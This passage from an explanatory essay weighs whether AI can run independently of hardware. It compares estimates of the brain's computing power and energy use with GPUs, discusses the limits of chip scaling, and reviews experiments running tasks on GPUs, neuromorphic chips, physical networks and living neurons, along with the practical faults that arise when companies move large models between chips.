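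Carlsmith used four methods and put most weight on the first, which adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He thinks an average neuron sends between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. Simple models of how a spike affects the next neuron take about 1 FLOP per spike, and he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks the same range plausibly also covers learning and the computation that determines when each neuron fires.

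The obvious worry is that the chemistry Chirimuuta emphasises would add a lot of computation. Carlsmith accepts that chemical signals and glia may matter to how well a brain works, but he doubts that they add much to the total, because they tend to be slower than spikes, less precisely targeted, or less common. His argument is reasonable for slow signals, which a computer would need to update less often, but less reassuring about processes inside a single neuron. He notes that one neural network built to imitate a neuron in detail could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain.

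His second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second could do the retina's job of detecting edges and motion, which implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately imply between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith also tried image recognition. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed what share of the visual cortex does this job and how much more computing the network would need to be as good as a person. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give totals from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁷.

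The third method uses Landauer's limit. A brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer had to erase as many bits per operation as today's multiplier circuits do, the same power would allow about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A computer might need more than this to match a brain, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOP, and some computations need very few erasures. Carlsmith still thinks this is unlikely, partly because several of the experts were confident that it wouldn't need more.

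The last method, which Carlsmith examined only briefly, is based on how much information the brain can move around. One comparison with the V100, an older Nvidia chip, suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Another, based on how fast supercomputers search through networks of connections, suggested between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The methods are less independent than they look, since they all depend on the same poor understanding of how neurons process information. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates. Other writers use higher figures for the brain, such as the 10¹⁸ operations a second in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026).

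### The brain and the chip compared

Published figures for the brain's power also vary. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts, while *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* gives about 20. At 17 watts, a brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, or 0.017 picojoules. The H100's 0.7 picojoules is about 40 times more. The result changes completely across Carlsmith's main range:

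| Assumed computing power of the brain | Brain's energy per operation, at 17 watts | Compared with an H100 at 0.7 picojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.7 picojoules | The chip is about 2.4 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.017 picojoules | The brain is about 40 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.00017 picojoules | The brain is about 4,000 times more efficient |

Using 12 or 20 watts instead would change the middle figure only to about 58 or 35. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of operations.

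People often make the gap sound larger by comparing whole machines. The paper on brain-inspired technologies points out that the brain uses less than a millionth as much power as the world's largest supercomputer, but the supercomputer also does much more arithmetic. According to the paper on superintelligence, Frontier, the fastest machine when it appeared, drew 21 million watts and performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly 1,700 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Per operation, Frontier used about 730 times as much energy as the brain, and some of that energy went to arithmetic more precise than AI models need.

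*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, and that the Landauer limit for the same work is 2.37 watts, though it calls this limit a rough reference. By that estimate, the brain would be within 26% of the best that physics allows. But if the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second at 17 watts, each operation uses nearly six million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as information. The paper treats every new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erasing the previous stretch, so it counts an enormous number of erased bits. If most of that detail doesn't affect what a person does, a computer wouldn't have to reproduce it, and the brain would be much further from the limit for the work that does affect behavior.

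Even if chips need far more energy than a brain, the electricity may cost little. An H100 running at full power draws 0.7 kilowatts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at the American industrial price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues use. If a brain's work took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would need a hundred of these chips and about $7 of electricity an hour. The chips would cost $3 million at the August 2023 price of $30,000 each. A company could afford that for some jobs, and so could any government. If the work took 10²¹ FLOP/s, matching one person would need a million chips and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Thagard's objection would then be very strong, but Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that so much is necessary.

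These estimates cover only arithmetic, and memory could be a bigger obstacle. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. He didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the connections at every time step. Storing them all would take the memory of about 71,000 H200s. A computer might not need a stored number for every synapse to match what people can do, just as it might not need a FLOP for every spike. Still, the claim that one H100 roughly equals one brain leaves out memory and assumes that somebody has already written or trained the software.

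### Are chips nearly as good as they will get?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks people who expect much more from silicon have forgotten that computation is physical. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the difficulty of moving data. A processor has several caches, which are small stores of memory on the chip. They use the same technology, but larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further. As transistors shrink, arithmetic needs fewer resources and memory needs relatively more. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that its memory could never supply data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

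Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once. They added circuits specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, put faster memory beside the processor, and went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Dettmers, who did some of the research on low-precision numbers, says there is little left to gain from going lower. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

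The other half of Dettmers's argument is that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. For years, much of that growth came from better GPUs. If they stop improving, all of it has to come from buying more chips, and Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also argues that artificial general intelligence will not happen, but he defines it to include physical work such as factory and household tasks, so part of that conclusion is about robots rather than chips.

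Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that existing models are weak evidence of what the newest chips can do, because developers trained them on older chips, and that the largest clusters of new GPUs had barely begun to have an effect.

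Full use of the chips would make training at most about five times faster. Developers can make this substantial gain only once, and they will not get all of it. Utilisation is low partly because the arithmetic circuits have to wait for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Low utilisation also makes chips less efficient relative to the brain. If an H100 drew full power while doing a fifth of its maximum work, it would use 3.5 picojoules per useful operation, about 200 times the brain's central figure. The actual figure would be lower, because idle circuits use less power.

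The two men agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. According to the notes to their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they converged on the view that AI's impact comes from usefulness and wide adoption. By then Dettmers was also telling his readers that they should have AI agents write more than 90% of their code and text.

His forecast has so far been more accurate about chips than about AI systems. In the essay, he repeated an earlier suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvement afterward. That was wrong. Ten months later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in theoretical computer science. Developers also kept making models bigger, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2. His separate forecast that scaling had one or two more years left allowed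 for progress in 2026, and it will fail only if scaling is still yielding worthwhile gains after 2027.

Nvidia planned to follow its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, with Rubin. A Rubin rack should do roughly twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, so calling GPUs finished was too strong. But few, if any, models released in 2026 can have been trained on Rubin, which supports Fu's point that models lag behind the hardware. Prices fit Dettmers's argument better. At the American price Reuters reported in April 2026, a B300 server costs almost $69,000 per chip, compared with $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. The newer figure includes the rest of the server and probably reflects high demand. Even so, a chip that costs twice as much has to do more than twice as much work to give its buyer more computing per dollar.

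Dettmers also predicted that further improvements would be trade-offs, and the memory design in *RPU* is one. In its designers' model, the memory would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3e, and provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. But each module would hold 192 times less data, and each gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much. This could be a very good trade-off for a chip that needs speed more than capacity. Many such trade-offs could still add up to a lot of progress.

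### How far away the limits are

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient conventional silicon chips can become. They set a plausible range for each relevant quantity, such as voltage, wire length and the number of transistors that switch per operation, and then sampled combinations at random. Their central estimate is about a 200-fold improvement on the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. GPUs had been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take around 21 years. A chip at the central estimate would use about 0.0034 picojoules per 16-bit operation. That would make it five times more efficient than the brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but 20 times less efficient if the brain performs 10¹⁷.

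Speed may reach its limit earlier than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted trends to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. It forecast that today's kind of GPU would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, slightly later than Dettmers's date. The forecast leaves out chips with several stacked layers of transistors, which could delay the limit.

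Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, looks much further ahead. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as extra hardware. Halving the number of operations needed for the same result doubles effective compute. Forethought ignores human constraints such as regulation and considers three sources of growth.

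Forethought estimates that software has the most room for improvement, by a factor of about 10¹². It estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and it assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, then still in the future, with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be 10⁵ times less efficient at learning than a person. Forethought then multiplies this by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying, the data could be much better, and evolution probably did not find the best way to learn. This gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² on a log scale.

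Forethought bases its estimate of how much chips could improve on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit operation might erase about ten bits, so a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought assumes that current chips do 10¹³, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 10⁶. Ho and colleagues' factor of 200 is the part of this that conventional technology could achieve. The third source of growth is making more chips. AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, giving a factor of about 10⁵. Multiplying the factors from all three sources gives 10²³.

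The software estimate is the least certain. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years does 10²⁴ operations, so Forethought's figure for a lifetime of learning matches Carlsmith's central estimate and has the same uncertainty. If the brain worked at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, it would use 100 times more computation to learn, and the room for better software would shrink by the same factor. The chip estimate is optimistic because it assumes that erasing each bit uses the minimum possible energy. Ho and colleagues allow ten to a hundred times more for reliability and think even a very efficient 4-bit operation would switch at least 30 transistors. Reversible computing might get around this, but nobody has built a reversible computer that could do the work of an AI chip.

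Forethought and Dettmers could both be right. Progress could be very slow and expensive even if the physical limit is far away, and Forethought itself says that progress could slow long before reaching it. Dettmers mostly argues that progress is expensive. But to conclude that silicon can't reach some level of ability, he would also need to know how much computing that ability takes, which his essay doesn't estimate.

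### Why the answer depends on the task

Carlsmith assumes from the outset that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can. His estimate depends on this assumption, because a brain has no FLOP/s rating until somebody decides which of its activities a computer would need to reproduce. The size of the estimate is therefore no evidence that a computer could do the task. We can use energy figures to work out the limits of what is possible on a given amount of power, and to compare two machines that do the same job, but not to determine whether a particular ability needs neurons.

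An average for the whole brain also hides enormous differences between tasks. Suppose someone spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper. At 17 watts, their brain uses about 5,000 joules. Even if an H100 needed a thousand operations to do the same multiplication, it would use less than a billionth of a joule, about seven trillion times less than the brain. Yet Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain makes it 40 times more efficient than the chip. Evolution has had far longer to improve abilities such as catching a ball or recognising a face, so the brain's advantage there could easily be greater than 40 times. The only way to find out is to measure the same task on both kinds of hardware.

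## Experiments that run one task on very different hardware

Researchers have tried similar tasks on hardware ranging from two types of Nvidia GPU to human neurons in a dish. The GPU experiments used real language models. Most of the others used tiny tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or hitting a ball in a simple video game, so they are weak evidence about the resources general ability would require on unusual hardware, though better evidence about what is possible at all.

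### The same model on different GPUs

Even switching between two types of Nvidia GPU can change a model's answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems. It ran each model on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (the L40S and the A100), either two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding, so in theory each model should have given the same answers on all 12.

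The largest differences in accuracy came from a set of 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One model, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, had a standard deviation in its score of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so this is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was only 1.04 points. The length of its answer to a given AIME problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

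These differences come from rounding. The models used bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a chip adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and after it adds 0.0027, the sum rounds down to 1 again. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, computes them in parallel, and combines them in an order that depends partly on the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the order can change even on a single GPU, because the GPU processes each question in a batch with others.

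As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, these tiny errors usually make no difference, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But they can change the order of two tokens that are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued from different words. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write thousands of tokens and often have near ties.

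More precise arithmetic almost eliminates the problem. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems differed between set-ups, compared with over 90% in bfloat16. However, 32-bit inference takes twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote a program that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which gives nearly the same consistency with 34% less memory than full 32-bit.

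This experiment is mostly reassuring about portability, because the model's ability seems to have changed very little even though individual answers changed a lot. When the researchers sampled the reasoning model's tokens with some randomness and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, its bfloat16 score had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points across different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. That test did not compare types of GPU, and all the models were much smaller than Kimi K2. Rounding is also separate from the software faults that can make a commercial model perform worse on one kind of chip than on another.

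### A language model on a 1982 home computer

In 2026 a developer known as gizmo64k ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, on an unmodified Commodore 64, a home computer released in 1982. According to Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, the model has two layers and about 25,000 one-byte weights, and fits on a floppy disk. The computer's processor runs at 1 megahertz and takes about 60 seconds to produce each token.

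Turing's work on universal machines implied that this was possible. The speed is more informative, because it gives a rough idea of how long a modern model would take on the same computer. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion weights for each token, 1.28 million times as many as the Commodore model has. If the time grows in proportion, each token would take 1.28 million minutes, or about 2.4 years. At 1.4 tokens per word, a 500-word answer would take about 1,700 years. An H200 can read the same 32 billion weights from its memory in about 7 milliseconds.

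This calculation leaves out memory. A Commodore has 64 kilobytes, so it would take about 15 million of them to hold Kimi K2's one-terabyte file. Although Kimi K2 is therefore independent of its hardware in principle, a Commodore is useless for running it in practice.

There is a lot of usable hardware between a Commodore and an H200. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with about 25 billion weights, on an old Intel server processor. The model uses about 3.8 billion of its weights for each token, but a Commodore would still take three and a half months to produce one. The Xeon can do arithmetic faster than it can fetch weights, so the guide recommends speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, making better use of each weight fetched. The guide argues that this technique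 helps an ordinary processor more than it helps a GPU, so software can make up for some of the older machine's disadvantage.

### A fly's brain on ordinary and brain-inspired chips

Researchers have also moved a task from living neurons to silicon. They started from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. To make one for the fruit fly, scientists sliced a fly's brain very thinly, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and used software to trace the neurons. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that people then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing.

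*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from this map, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, whose effect fades over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses and on whether the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits other cells. The researchers chose the effect of a single synapse themselves and took the other settings from earlier work.

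Activating the simulated neurons that detect sugar made a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its feeding tube fire in every run. In a control with randomly shuffled connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They also compared the simulation with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its feeding tube. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92. But the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, and guessing "no" would have found none.

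This is evidence against the strongest version of the chemical objection to hardware independence, because the simulation leaves out nearly all of the chemistry that Chirimuuta considers important. But one of the simulation's failures supports her. A type of neuron called Usnea is important for feeding in real flies but had no such role in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it relies on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the simulation leaves out. When they suppressed a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, but only in those neurons, feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced the neurons completely. So some of the chemistry matters, although a better simulation might include this part with little extra computation.

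Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, then moved the simulation to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, but still digital silicon. Each has many small cores with their own memory, and a core sends a message only when one of its simulated neurons fires. The most heavily connected neuron, with 10,356 incoming connections, needed more memory than a core has. The researchers therefore let connections of equal strength share a memory entry, which reduced the maximum to 165 entries per neuron. Sharing works because the simulated fly never learns, so the strengths don't change.

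A conventional simulator took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the sugar experiment. The Loihi chips took 0.054 seconds, making them about 82 times faster, and 0.012 seconds with coarser time steps. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active, which suits a chip that computes mostly when neurons fire. When the researchers made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the chips were only two to three times faster than the simulator. Most neurons fired at about the same rate on the chips as in the original simulation. The researchers traced the remaining differences to two simplifications they had made to fit the chip. When they added the same simplifications to the simulation on an ordinary computer, the results matched.

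A GPU can also run a fly simulation quickly. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of a newer connectome with 166,700 neurons, which runs 1.46 times faster than real time on one gaming card. The 12 Loihi chips ran the sugar experiment nearly 19 times faster than real time with the same time step. The simulations differ in inputs and activity levels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that brain-inspired chips are useful for this job without being necessary.

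A large language model would be harder to run on brain-inspired chips. A Loihi 2 core has 128 kilobytes for storing connections, and each chip in the fly experiment had 120 usable cores, or about 15 megabytes in total. Kimi K2's weights would therefore fill more than 60,000 Loihi 2 chips, compared with eight H200s. A language model designed for such chips might make much better use of them, but the fly simulation is no evidence that it would run efficiently, because a fly's brain is small and mostly inactive.

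### What the simulated fly can do with a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain simulation to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The program simulates 15 milliseconds of brain activity, passes a few of the brain's outputs to the body, simulates 15 milliseconds of movement and sends new sensory signals back to the brain.

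The simulated brain controlled less of the fly's behavior than the video suggested. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, but the program reads only a handful of them. Their signals set a speed, a direction or an action such as grooming, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that job in a living fly, and that Eon simulated none of them. Eon describes the visual signals as somewhat "decorative", because they barely affect what the simulated fly does. The simulation also can't learn and has almost nothing corresponding to hunger or other internal states.

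The newer connectome includes the nerve cord, and after its release in 2026 hobbyists posted videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration shows a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it had learned a single track and could not play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or retrained the connections themselves. Systems like these might play just as well with the wiring shuffled. The videos alone can't rule this out, but the control that Shiu and colleagues used would settle the question.

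### Networks made of light, circuits and metal

All the machines described so far are digital computers. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, instead built neural networks from an optical, an electronic and a mechanical system. In the mechanical one, a loudspeaker shakes a small metal plate. The shaking encodes both the input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and a set of adjustable numbers that act as weights. The plate's vibrations provide the output, which can be used as the input to another round of shaking, just as one layer of an ordinary network feeds the next.

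Such a system is difficult to train with backpropagation, the usual method for ordinary networks, which works backwards from an error to calculate how changing each weight would reduce it. This calculation requires an accurate mathematical description of the network, and a real metal plate never matches its description exactly. The researchers therefore used physics-aware training, which sends each example through the real device but does the backward calculation on a digital model of it. Because the errors come from the real device, the weights adapt to its actual behaviour even when the model is slightly wrong.

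These networks are good evidence for independence in principle, since the same training method worked on light, circuits and metal. They are much weaker evidence for practical independence, because training needed a digital computer's help and the tasks were very easy by current standards. Other physical networks are also small. The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2018 network that recognised vowels with four tiny magnetic oscillators. *Training all-mechanical neural networks for task learning through in situ backpropagation* (2024) describes how to do the backward step in the mechanical network itself, which would reduce the need for a digital model.

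The main attraction of physical networks is their potential to save energy. Wright and colleagues think they could become orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than conventional processors. The paper on all-mechanical networks cites an optical network that uses less than one photon per multiplication. A photon of green light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, nearly two million times less than an H100 uses for one operation. But this comparison counts only the light, and a complete machine also needs a light source, detectors and electronics to convert the data. For a large model, it would also have to store and fetch the weights, which already uses much of the energy in ordinary chips.

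### Mortal computation

Physics-aware training adapts weights to one particular device, and they may work less well on another. Hinton proposes accepting this limitation to save power by using analogue hardware whose quirks differ from one device to the next. In 2022 he called this approach mortal computation. It no longer separates software from hardware, and *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that what the system has learned disappears when the hardware fails.

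Backpropagation is a poor fit for such hardware because, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out, it requires perfect knowledge of the computation that produced the output. Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, only runs the network forwards, once on real data and once on false data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for real data and low for false data. This adjustment doesn't require knowledge of what the other layers are doing, or even of exactly how the layer's own components work.

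So far there is little evidence that the forward-forward method can compete with backpropagation. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* repeated Hinton's results on handwritten digits and also tried the method on film reviews, both small tasks. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) notes that Hinton had difficulty adapting it to convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and that it can be sensitive to settings such as the threshold between high and low activity. The review of physical networks lists an optical network trained with the method, so at least one group has used it beyond ordinary computers.

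Mortal computation would matter for policy if it worked at scale. A leaked file of weights would be of little use, so a thief would have to take the machine or train a second machine to imitate its answers. But a company that wanted to serve millions of people could not copy one trained model to thousands of machines. It would have to train each machine separately, which only very large energy savings would justify.

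### Living neurons playing Pong

Living tissue is the hardware least like an AI chip. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, reports that each culture had about a million cells. The researchers connected the cultures to a version of Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the activity of cells elsewhere in the culture moved the paddle up or down.

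A hit produced a short, regular burst of stimulation, and a miss produced four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The researchers were testing a theory that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. If the theory is right, a culture should learn to hit the ball without any other reward.

Their main experiment had 399 sessions, 239 of them with cultures that received information about the game. In the 160 control sessions, the paddle responded to a chip with no cells, to a culture that received no information about the ball, or to random noise from a computer. The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15. Only the cultures that received the information improved, and in the later period they averaged more hits per rally than any of the controls.

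A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses, some received silence instead, and for others the game simply continued after a miss. All received information about the ball, but only those with the usual feedback improved. Together, the controls are good evidence that the cells were responding to the consequences of their activity.

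The cells learned very little. On long rallies, which the researchers defined as more than three hits in a row, the human cells significantly outperformed only the random noise. They had done worse than an empty chip in the first five minutes, so part of their improvement was catching up. Performance also didn't improve significantly over the three days of the second experiment. An ordinary computer can play Pong almost perfectly with a few lines of code that move the paddle towards the ball.

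Still, the cultures might need less practice. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Needing less practice would be very useful for a robot that can break things while it learns. It matters much less for a video game, because a computer can play thousands of games in the time a culture takes to play one.

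Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence based on living neurons might arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are inherently efficient. Artificial systems have advanced faster since then, and models on ordinary AI chips now solve major open problems in mathematics. Neurons are also slow to prepare and hard to replace. One type of culture of human neurons took 73 days to develop synchronised bursts of activity, and all the cultures needed a supply of nutrients. Nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, so each new culture has to learn the game from the beginning.

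## What happens when companies move large models between chips

Chips are scarce, and companies that sell access to large models can buy whatever is available if they can use several makes. Copying the file of weights to new hardware is easy, and most of the work is in the software between the model and the chip.

### The software between a model and a chip

A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, Google's JAX or Huawei's MindSpore. The code describes the model as a series of operations, such as multiplying one grid of numbers by another, without specifying how a chip should carry them out. A compiler then translates the operations into instructions for one type of chip.

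The compiler's code for the most demanding operations is often too slow, so engineers write routines called kernels, which control when the chip fetches each block of numbers and which circuits process it. For Nvidia chips they mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and for Ascend chips they use Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so other software manages the links between chips.

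When the chip changes, most of the framework code can stay the same, but engineers need a different compiler and have to rewrite or replace the kernels. They may also have to divide the model among the chips differently, since the best division depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast the links between them are.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives an idea of how much work this is. In its simplest form, the V4 model would have consisted of hundreds of small operations. DeepSeek replaced most of them with larger kernels, including one that sends data between chips while it calculates. In the company's tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, sending data this way made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than a strong conventional version. However, the code that DeepSeek released for it is in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

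The method also needs fast enough links. For the larger V4 model, each chip has to exchange about one byte for every 6,144 operations, so a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes a second. With a slower link, the chip would spend part of its time waiting, however good the code was.

Shared software can reduce the work of moving models between chips. *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei wrote a plug-in that lets vLLM run models on Ascend chips. The article also describes FlagOS, a Chinese system that supports 35 chips from 21 makers and lets engineers adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. A day may be enough to get a model running, but making it run fast can take much longer.

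### Faults in Claude on Google's chips

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It aims for the same quality on all of them, but fell short in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. In one, which was unrelated to the type of chip, Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

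The other two faults occurred on TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault began with an attempt to fix an older one. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random from the most probable. The model is spread across many chips, so the chips have to combine their results to find those tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that on TPUs the most probable token sometimes disappeared during this step. Claude calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, two steps that should have agreed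 on the most probable token used slightly different numbers, and the token could be dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround, then in August 2025 rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out. It didn't realise that the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. On TPUs the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave the right results on ordinary processors.

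Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, ten days after introducing it. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints from users. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the most probable tokens.

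Anthropic didn't publish a measure of how much worse the answers became, so we can't use the episode to estimate how much quality a model typically loses when it changes chips. But it shows that the work of supporting a new chip continues after the model has moved. Each additional type of chip needs engineers who understand it and tests sensitive enough to catch rare errors.

Other companies have made much bigger mistakes. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites tests by Epoch AI in which the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company was serving it. Guessing would score about 25% because the questions are multiple choice with four options, so a score near zero suggests a broken set-up rather than a less precise chip.

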